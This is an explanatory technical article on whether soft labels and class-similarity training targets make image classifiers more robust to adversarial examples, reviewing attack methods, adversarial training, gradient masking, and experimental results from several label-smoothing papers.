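# Soft labels and class-similarity targets as a defence against adversarial examples

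## Class labels as training targets, and what adversarial robustness means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled pictures, usually with one-hot labels, which are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, the one-hot label for a picture of a cat is (1, 0, 0), so dog and truck count as equally wrong. A soft label gives some probability to the other classes, for instance (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). If it gives more probability to classes that are more similar to the correct one, as in (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), it is called a class-similarity target.

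Since about 2016, researchers have proposed soft labels as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. Soft labels are appealing partly because, once they exist, using them adds almost no training time. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that adversarial training, the main alternative, can take 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Labels that encode class similarity also have an intuitive appeal, because a network that has learned how different cats are from trucks ought to be harder to trick into confusing them.

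That leaves two separate questions. The first is whether softening the labels makes a network harder to fool. The second is whether the class similarity in the label contributes anything, or whether the same amount of probability spread evenly over the wrong classes would do as well. An experiment that compares (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) only with (1, 0, 0) cannot answer the second question, because it changes softness and similarity at once. A comparison with (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) can answer it, because that label puts the same total probability on the wrong classes but carries no similarity information.

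### From logits to loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, and dividing each by this sum gives the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat.

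Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, where $q$ is the label. With a one-hot label, only the term for the correct class is nonzero, so the loss in the example is −log 0.867, or 0.143. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - q_k$: −0.133 for cat, 0.117 for dog, 0.016 for truck. A training step therefore raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The label is 0 for both dog and truck, so the step lowers the dog logit more only because the network currently gives dog a higher probability.

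Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the loss can also be put in terms of logit gaps, as *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does. Write $M_j = z_y - z_j$ for the logit of the correct class $y$ minus the logit of a wrong class $j$. For a one-hot label the loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-M_j}\Big)$$

The gaps in the example are 2 and 4. Every term in the sum is positive when the gaps are finite, so the loss reaches zero only when all of them are infinite. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gaps. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 cuts it from 0.143 to 0.018 without changing the ranking of the classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced label smoothing, makes this point about one-hot labels and connects it with overfitting and overconfidence. When a label gives every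 class a nonzero probability, finite gaps can match it exactly, so the loss is lowest at those gaps.

### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature. Robustness to wrong training labels is how well a network learns when, for example, some of the cats in its training set are labelled "dog". Robustness to shifted or corrupted data is how well it handles test pictures that are blurred, noisy or from another camera, when nobody chose the change to cause a mistake. Adversarial robustness is how well it handles the worst case, in which someone searches for the change that does the most harm. Soft labels could plausibly improve any one of these without improving the others.

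Small changes chosen to cause errors can reduce a network's accuracy far more than much larger random noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described adversarial examples in deep networks, and some of its tests used handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes found by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

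A claim of adversarial robustness needs a stated limit on how much the attacker may change the picture, because an attacker with no limit can replace it altogether. The most common limit is on the largest change to any single pixel value, which the L∞ norm measures. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so at the usual limit of 8/255 the attacker may change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 for the larger pictures of ImageNet. The limit is a convention, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark that no distance of this kind measures human perception perfectly.

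### How attacks work

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel value by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

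$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the network's weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually starting from a random point within the limit. After each step it clips the picture back into the permitted range and computes the gradient again at the new point.

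A transfer attack needs no access to the target network. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target, which often works. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits that produced error rates from 2% to 87% on networks other than the ones they were made for.

Attacks can also be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong answer, or targeted, succeeding only with a particular one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. Class-similarity targets could make a network's mistakes milder without making them rarer. Robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit, would not reflect this,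 because it counts mistaking a cat for a dog the same as mistaking a cat for a truck.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far trains the network on attacked pictures, generated afresh as the weights change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

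The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ within the limit that gives the highest loss on each picture. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps per picture. Because the formula still includes the label $y$, soft labels can be used in adversarial training or as an alternative to it. Some later work uses them in adversarial training to counter robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

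Their results also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The network's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered pictures, was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network got 45.8% right under a 20-step white-box PGD attack and 64.2% right on adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy. On examples transferred from an ordinarily trained copy it got 86.0% right, which is so close to its clean accuracy that this test alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

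Training on random noise protects a network against FGSM far less than training on FGSM examples does. In a control experiment on digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random pixel changes of the same maximum size as the FGSM changes. These networks misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with no defence and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out across many pixels, while an attacker chooses each change to push the network's output in the same direction.

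### Why a failed attack proves little

Athalye and colleagues stress that a defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack is enough to refute the defence. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on the network's robustness, because a better attack can lower it. High accuracy under a weak attack is therefore little evidence of robustness.

Gradient masking is the most common reason an attack fails against a network that is still vulnerable. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so if it is zero, random or wrong, they fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Large logits alone can cause this. When the probability of the correct class is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse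 Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD barely worked against the network as released. After they divided all its logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, the same attack measured its vulnerability much more accurately.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs:

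- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100% success;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger limit does not raise the attack's success.

The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound, though other researchers began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that masking can occur without them. Masking can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports it in some runs of TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, but not in others that differed only in the random seed.

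AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, is a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters to tune. The first is a version of PGD that picks its own step sizes. The second uses the same method with a different loss, a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping the ones that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because one can miss what another finds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the first attack left 89% accuracy and the second left none. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13.

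AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. In Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard, the most robust CIFAR-10 network reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. A perfect score under AutoAttack may not be possible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people classify only about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly, because roughly a tenth no longer look like their label.

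However, a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns for a specific defence, for instance by choosing another loss or targeting the component the defence relies on. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion may be becoming outdated. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best AI agent broke 18 of 24 textbook-style defences, though only 9 of 51 with real research code.

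### A linear estimate of the change needed

How large a change does it take to turn a cat into a dog? Shafahi and colleagues give a rough answer by treating the logits as linear in the pixel values. A small change $\delta$ then moves each logit by the dot product of $\delta$ with that logit's input gradient, the list of its sensitivities to every pixel value. The answer flips from class $y$ to class $j$ once

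$$z_y + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x z_y \;<\; z_j + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x z_j$$

The most damaging change moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that closes the gap. The contributions then add up to $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the difference between the two gradients, which is the sum of its absolute values. So the flip requires

$$\varepsilon \;>\; \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

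The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it.

For the cat picture, the gap is 2 to dog and 4 to truck. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the denominator is 100 for both classes, the estimate is 0.02 (about 5/255) for dog and 0.04 (about 10/255) for truck. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an average difference of about 0.03 per value gives a denominator of roughly 100. By these estimates, an attacker limited to 8/255 can reach dog but not truck.

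Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the gap to dog to 0.2 and the denominator to 10, so the estimate remains 0.02. The network looks less confident and its gradients are ten times smaller, but it is exactly as easy to fool. A defence has to raise the ratio of gap to denominator. Soft labels limit the gaps by design, so they can help only if they shrink the denominator by a larger factor. If the gap to dog falls from 2 to 1 and the denominator from 100 to 40, the estimate rises to 0.025. If the denominator falls only to 60, the estimate drops to 0.017, and the network trained on soft labels is easier to fool than the original.

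A method can raise the ratio by widening the gap, by making each logit less sensitive to the pixels, or by aligning the gradients of different classes, so that a pixel change that lowers the cat logit also lowers the dog logit. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both the gaps and the gradients, but the gradients far more.

The linearity assumption is strong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random directions, so the estimate is less reliable in the direction an attacker would use. A network can also have a small gradient at the original image and a large one a short distance away. Its ratio will then look excellent, but PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, may still find an adversarial example.

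## How a target that encodes class similarity is built and how it changes the loss

A class-similarity target mixes the one-hot label with a second vector that describes which other classes resemble the correct one. If $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the one-hot label for class $y$, the general form is

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}_y + \alpha A_y$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the share of probability that moves to the wrong classes. Many papers call it $\varepsilon$, which is also the symbol for the attacker's limit. $A$ is a matrix with one row and one column per class, and row $A_y$ holds the similarities of class $y$ to the others. Each row's entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the entry for $y$ itself is 0, so the correct class keeps $1-\alpha$. Label smoothing is the special case in which all the other entries are equal. Its usual version also gives the correct class an equal share of $\alpha$,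 which makes little difference when there are many classes.

In an example with the classes automobile, truck and donkey, the row for automobile might be (0, 0.8, 0.2). If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the target for a picture of an automobile is (0.80, 0.16, 0.04). Spreading the same weight evenly over the other two classes gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.10).

### The gradient and the optimal logit gaps

The effect on training is easiest to see with the cross-entropy written in logits. The logarithm of $p_k$ is $z_k$ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and the target sums to 1, so

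$$L = \log \sum_{i} e^{z_i} - \sum_k q_k z_k$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ gives $p_j$ from the first term and $q_j$ from the second:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, as with one-hot labels, but the target for a wrong class is no longer 0. Suppose the network sees a picture of an automobile and assigns probabilities of 0.80 to automobile, 0.10 to truck and 0.10 to donkey. Even smoothing sets the targets to these same values, so all three gradients are zero. The class-similarity targets are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, which give gradients of 0, −0.06 and 0.06, so the next training step raises the truck logit and lowers the donkey logit.

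The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target. Since $p_y/p_j = e^{z_y - z_j}$, the optimal gap between the correct class and a wrong class $j$ is

$$z_y - z_j = \ln\frac{q_y}{q_j} = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha A_{yj}}$$

For the automobile this gives:

| Target | Probabilities (automobile, truck, donkey) | Optimal gap to truck | Optimal gap to donkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | (1, 0, 0) | infinite | infinite |
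| Even smoothing | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Class similarity | (0.80, 0.16, 0.04) | 1.61 | 3.00 |

Written in terms of the gaps $M_j = z_y - z_j$, the loss is the one-hot loss plus a charge for wide gaps:

$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-M_j}\Big) + \sum_{j \neq y} q_j M_j$$

In the example, the penalty for each extra unit of gap is 0.16 for truck and 0.04 for donkey. Training pulls the gaps towards the values the formula gives, but a real network will not match them exactly on every picture, because all automobiles share one target and do not look alike.

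### A narrower gap to the easiest wrong class

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, and the easiest one to reach is often similar to the true class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) found that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats tend to end in "dog", and that an ordinarily trained network represents cats and dogs close together. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak (2021) found that for 71% of the adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another, the wrong answer was among the five classes the model had ranked highest for the original picture. Many of the untargeted errors also fell in semantically similar classes. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses this pattern to test models by choosing the most and least similar classes as attack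 targets, and reports that similarity between class labels predicts how models behave.

A class-similarity target reduces the optimal logit gap between the true class $y$ and the classes similar to it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability moved off the true class and $A_{yj}$ the share of it that class $j$ receives. Compared with even smoothing over the same $K-1$ wrong classes, the optimal gap to class $j$ changes by $-\ln\big((K-1)A_{yj}\big)$, so it shrinks whenever $j$ gets more than an equal share. With 100 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap to a similar class that receives a fifth of the moved probability is 3.81, compared with 6.79 under even smoothing.

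The gap from automobile to truck is 23% narrower under the class-similarity target than under even smoothing. By the linear estimate, an automobile therefore becomes easier to turn into a truck if the difference between the two logits' input gradients shrinks by less than 23%. No experiment supports this deduction from the two formulas, and it shares the linear estimate's weaknesses. It does show that the intuitive case for these targets is incomplete, because moving automobiles further from donkeys does not help against an attacker who will accept "truck" as the wrong label.

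The gradients might shrink enough. If the network scores automobile and truck partly on shared features such as wheels, a change that hides the wheels lowers both logits and does little to close the gap between them. A target that keeps the two logits close could encourage such sharing. But the network can also reach the narrower gap by scaling down the difference between the two logits, which leaves the estimate unchanged. We would have to measure which of these happens. The target is more likely to help against a targeted attack from automobile to donkey, because that gap is 44% wider than under even smoothing.

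### Negi, Chan and Mahoor's mixed cross-entropy loss

Negi, Chan and Mahoor (2018), in *Leveraging Class Similarity to Improve Deep Neural Network Robustness*, worked out one of the more explicit versions of this proposal. They derive the similarities from the training pictures, before any network is trained, in four steps:

1. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, finds directions in the space of pictures along which the classes differ most. The number of directions is one less than the number of classes, so nine for CIFAR-10.
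2. Each training picture is projected onto these directions, and the average over a class gives one vector $v_i$ per class.
3. The cosine distance between two class vectors, $d = 1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)$, runs from 0 for vectors in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. The function $s = 1/(1+e^{d})$ turns it into a similarity.
4. Dividing each row of similarities by its sum gives $A$, with zeros on the diagonal.

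The mixed cross-entropy loss is then ordinary cross-entropy with the target $(1-\alpha)\mathbf{1}_y + \alpha A_y$. Negi and colleagues keep $\alpha$ below 0.5 so that the true label always has more weight than the similarities. The matrix is computed once per dataset and takes up about 40 kilobytes for 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 it looks sensible, with animals similar to other animals and vehicles to other vehicles.

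However, the similarity function is very flat. A distance of 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.45 and a distance of 1.2 gives 0.23, so a class whose vector points in nearly the same direction as the true class's gets only about twice the weight of one at slightly more than a right angle. The function's extremes, 0.50 and 0.12, differ by a factor of only 4.2, so the target (0.80, 0.16, 0.04), whose last two entries differ by a factor of 4, is close to the steepest it can produce.

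Suppose that one of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes lies at distance 0.2 and the other eight at 1.2. The similar class then gets 19.6% of the moved probability and each of the others gets 10.1%, compared with 11.1% each under even smoothing. About nine tenths of the moved probability is therefore spread evenly, and only the remaining tenth depends on similarity. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the optimal gap to the similar class is 3.02, compared with 3.58 under even smoothing. Any benefit from training on such a target could easily come from the smoothing.

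*Exploiting Class Similarity for Machine Learning with Confidence Labels* (2021) instead gives probability only to classes whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually a small group. This makes similarity matter much more, but every class outside the group has a target of exactly 0, so its optimal gap is infinite, as with a one-hot label.

Step 4 also generally makes $A$ asymmetric, although Negi and colleagues state that it is symmetric and that its columns therefore sum to 1 as its rows do. The similarities are symmetric before the division, but the rows generally have different sums, so dividing each row by its own sum breaks the symmetry. For example, if automobile and truck have a similarity of 0.45 to each other and 0.23 each to donkey, the automobile row sums to 0.68 and its donkey entry becomes 0.34. The donkey row sums to 0.46 and its automobile entry becomes 0.50. After the division,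 the automobile column sums to 1.16 and the donkey column to 0.68.

The loss uses only the rows, so training still works. A more practical problem is that normalising a row discards the absolute level of similarity. In the example, donkey resembles neither vehicle, but its target assigns as much probability to other classes as the target for automobile, which closely resembles one of them. *Semantic-embedded Similarity Prototype for Scene Recognition* (2023) keeps each class's similarity to itself in the row. The correct class then gets more probability in some rows than in others, which could unbalance training, so the method adjusts the diagonal entries until they are all equal.

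Negi and colleagues also tried a separate mixing weight for each class, learned together with the network. On a single picture, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_y} = \sum_{j \neq y} A_{yj} M_j$$

which is the average logit gap, weighted by similarity. It is positive whenever the correct class is ahead on average, so training pushes the weight towards 0 and the target back towards one-hot. The loss therefore needs extra penalty terms, one of which pulls the weights towards 0.5. The value on which a "learned" weight settles depends partly on how strong the designer makes these penalties. A further version of the loss would learn every entry of the matrix, but the experiments cover only the single weight and the weight per class.

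### What Negi and colleagues measured

The results on clean images are mixed. The table gives the accuracy with a single mixing weight:

| Network and dataset | One-hot (%) | Mixed loss (%) | Source of the one-hot figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.28 | 86.81 | other papers |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.14 | 63.79 | other papers |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 90.29 | 90.44 | other papers |
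| ResNet-152, CIFAR-100 | 68.24 | 67.99 | other papers |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 91.77 | 92.02 | own training |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 63.34 | 63.72 | own training |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.07 | 78.00 | own training |

The two large differences, a gain of 4.65 points and a loss of 1.47, come from comparisons with baselines that Negi and colleagues did not train themselves, so differences in training set-up could explain either. Those baselines also look weak, since the small ResNet-32 that Negi and colleagues did train beats both of the larger networks on CIFAR-10. Where they trained both networks in a comparison, the results differ by at most 0.4 points. Using learned weights for each class changed the results little. Accuracy on ImageNet was 78.15%, and the share of pictures with the correct class among the top five guesses rose from 93.89% to 94.13%.

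The word "robustness" in the paper's title refers to robustness against wrong training labels. To test this, the researchers paired the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random and swapped a growing percentage of the labels within each pair, leaving the test labels correct. Networks trained with the mixed loss performed better under the swaps. But because the pairing was random, a class's partner was usually not the class it most resembled, so the similarity matrix held no special information about the errors. Softening alone may have produced the benefit, but the experiments can't check this because they include no comparison with even smoothing, either here or on clean images.

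Negi and colleagues explain how to build the target and give a rationale for it, but they ran no adversarial attack, so we can't tell from their paper whether the resulting networks are any harder to fool.

### Similarity learned during training

Class similarities can also come from a network's own outputs, since it tends to split probability among classes it confuses. *Label Embedding Network* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2017) adds a second output layer to obtain them. Both output layers use the same internal features and learn from one-hot labels, but training the second layer does not change those features. Its logits are divided by a temperature of 2 to soften them, then used to train a similarity matrix with one row per class. A penalty applies when the second layer's probability for the correct class exceeds 0.9, because a nearly one-hot output contains hardly any information about the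 other classes.

The loss for the main output layer is then the sum of two cross-entropies, one with the one-hot label and one with the current row of the matrix. This sum equals twice the cross-entropy with the average of the two targets. That average is a class-similarity target of the general form, except that its entries change during training.

Compared with training on one-hot labels, Sun and colleagues' learned similarity matrix reduced average test error from 27.35% to 23.97% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.66% to 6.97% on CIFAR-10, over 20 runs each. The matrix put truck closest to automobile, dog closest to cat and horse closest to deer. A matrix saved from one run also helped when they used it to train a new network. They measured these errors on clean images, and one-hot labels were the only baseline.

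Yu and Verma (2022), in *Improving Model Training via Self-learned Label Representations*, question how much similarity such a matrix contains. They compared learned labels with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, the Label Embedding Network scored only 0.05. Sun and colleagues' examples are all nearest neighbours, whereas the correlation covers the whole ranking. A matrix can therefore get the closest class right and still rank the rest almost arbitrarily. Training length may also matter, since Yu and Verma trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10.

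Their own method, adaptive labels, scored between 0.47 and 0.61. It represents each class by a label embedding, the average of the network's output vectors over the training pictures of that class:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{1}{m_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $m_c$ is the number of pictures in class $c$ and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output vector for picture $x_i$. The probabilities are a softmax over the negative distances from a picture's output to all the class averages. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the averages.

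Although the averages reflect similarity, the cross-entropy still compares these probabilities with a one-hot label. No finite gap is therefore optimal, and the loss keeps falling as classes move apart. An optional term pushes them further apart. Adaptive labels thus work differently from the mixed target, and the gap formula does not apply to them. With the best variant, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 44.6% to 48.0% for one architecture, and training often reached the one-hot network's accuracy in less than half the time. These accuracies are low because training was short. Yu and Verma measured speed, accuracy and the match with WordNet, but not resistance to attack.

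*Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2024) stays closer to the general formula. It fixes $\alpha$ at 0.1 and learns the off-diagonal entries of $A$ during training, explicitly without requiring $A$ to be symmetric. Ordinary cross-entropy is unsuitable for learning these entries because it is linear in them, so it is lowest when all the moved probability goes to the wrong class that the network already favours. The paper therefore updates the matrix with a reversed cross-entropy, in which prediction and target swap places. This loss is lowest when the entries equal the network's average probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to sum to 1.

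Unlike the experiments of Negi and of Sun, those of Chhabra and colleagues include even smoothing. In the image tests where they trained all the networks under the same conditions, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher with the learned matrix than with even smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it was 79.98% with one-hot labels, 80.66% with even smoothing and 81.19% with the learned matrix. Distributing the moved probability according to similarity therefore seems to help a little on clean images. They did not test the learned matrix under attack.

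### Word vectors, hierarchies and class names

Class similarities can also come from sources other than the images. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) describes how to turn any vector description of the classes into targets called Semantically-Augmented Labels. The dot products between all pairs of class vectors form a similarity matrix, and each class's target is a weighted sum of its row in that matrix and its one-hot label.

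They tried two descriptions of the CIFAR-100 classes. One records each class's position in a hierarchy with five levels below the root, so that the dot product of two classes' vectors counts the levels they share. Maple and oak, for example, are both trees and share four levels. The other uses GloVe word vectors, which represent a word by the words that appear near it in text. These place "sea" near "shark" and "dolphin", although a hierarchy of objects would separate the sea from the animals.

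Top-1 error hardly changed, at 22.5% with one-hot labels, 22.7% with the hierarchy and 22.2% with word vectors. Mistake severity fell slightly, from 2.36 with one-hot labels to 2.22 with the hierarchy and 2.31 with word vectors. It measures the average number of levels one has to climb from a wrong answer to reach a category that also contains the right one.

Mistake severity can mislead because it averages over mistakes only. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) introduced soft labels based on a class hierarchy, with a setting that adjusts them from one-hot to uniform, and found a trade-off between the number of errors and their distance from the truth. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that as the labels follow the hierarchy more closely, the networks make about as many severe mistakes as before but many more mild ones, which lowers the average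 severity.

In Perotti and colleagues' rerun of those soft labels, the severity of mistakes at one setting fell from 2.36 to 2.21, but the error rate rose from 22.5% to 32.6%. Averaged over all pictures, with correct answers counted as 0, the distance from the truth grew from 0.53 to 0.72. Their own hierarchy labels did better, at 0.50. Robust accuracy counts all mistakes alike, so extra confusion between similar classes lowers it.

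Perotti and colleagues left adversarial robustness to later work. They suggest that semantic labels might smooth the boundaries between classes and keep, for example, turtles far from rifles. By the gap argument, this could help against an attacker who wants the network to answer "rifle". An attacker who accepts any error would look for a class more similar to turtle, for which the target sets a smaller gap. Later studies attacked networks trained on hierarchy-based targets, but mostly in combination with adversarial training.

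*Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) uses the same form of target for a different purpose, to make a network's confidence match how often it is right. *Complexity Induction* (2026) computes the similarities for such targets from the spelling of class names, deliberately ignoring their meaning. Spelling-based targets would make a useful control in a robustness experiment, because they are just as uneven as semantic ones but contain little information about which classes look alike.

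### Online label smoothing under attack

At least one later study did attack networks trained in the ordinary way on class-similarity targets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, build a soft label for each class by averaging the network's predictions over all the training pictures of that class that it classified correctly in the previous epoch. In the first epoch the soft labels are uniform. The loss gives equal weight to the one-hot label and the averaged one. They call the method online label smoothing and compare it with one-hot labels and with even smoothing. In accuracy (%), their results are:

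| Network and target | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-hot | 92.8 | 17.5 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, even smoothing | 93.2 | 20.5 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10, online label smoothing | 93.5 | 39.6 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet, one-hot | 76.3 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet, even smoothing | 77.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, online label smoothing | 77.7 | 24.2 | 25.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the class-similarity target gives nearly twice the accuracy of uniform label smoothing under both FGSM and PGD attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network learning from the average prediction for a class on every picture of that class. This makes the pictures cluster more tightly in the network's internal representation, so fewer of them lie near a boundary that an attacker could push them across. On ImageNet, the class-similarity target is more accurate only under PGD, and uniform smoothing is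 slightly more accurate under FGSM.

With online label smoothing on ImageNet, the one-step attack does more damage than the 20-step attack, which is the first item on Athalye and colleagues' list of symptoms of masked gradients. This is not conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues give a limit of 8 for FGSM but take their PGD settings from earlier work, so the two attacks may have had different limits. Either way, a single PGD configuration is weak evidence of robustness, and they used neither AutoAttack nor an attack adapted to their defence. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* found that the apparent robustness from uniform label smoothing breaks down when the attacker takes larger steps, restarts from new points or changes the initialisation. Online label smoothing is a closely related method, so it may have the same weakness.

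The experiment also does not isolate the effect of similarity, because the two targets in the table may differ in softness too. Uniform label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability to the wrong classes, while the amount that online label smoothing moves depends on how confident the network has become. Chhabra and colleagues observed on a dataset of clothing pictures that the online labels collapse towards one-hot as training proceeds. A better control would keep each class's online label but shuffle the probabilities among the wrong classes, so that in the label for automobile, truck's share goes to donkey. If the shuffled labels did equally well under strong attacks, similarity would not explain the benefit.

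## Knowledge distillation and the defensive distillation precedent

Most of the targets described so far give every picture of a class the same label. In knowledge distillation, a network called the teacher gives each picture its own soft label, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to compress large networks into small ones that need less computation to run. Later that year, other researchers turned it into a defence against adversarial examples. The defence seemed to stop almost every attack until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016.

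### What a teacher's outputs contain

A trained network gives some probability to every wrong class, and Hinton and colleagues point out that the relative sizes of these probabilities are informative. A network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The probabilities also differ between examples of the same class. For one handwritten 2, the network might put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and the chance of a 7 at one in a billion. For another 2, the two probabilities might be reversed. A similarity matrix can't represent these differences because it has only one row for all the 2s.

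Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy, so a student would learn little from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

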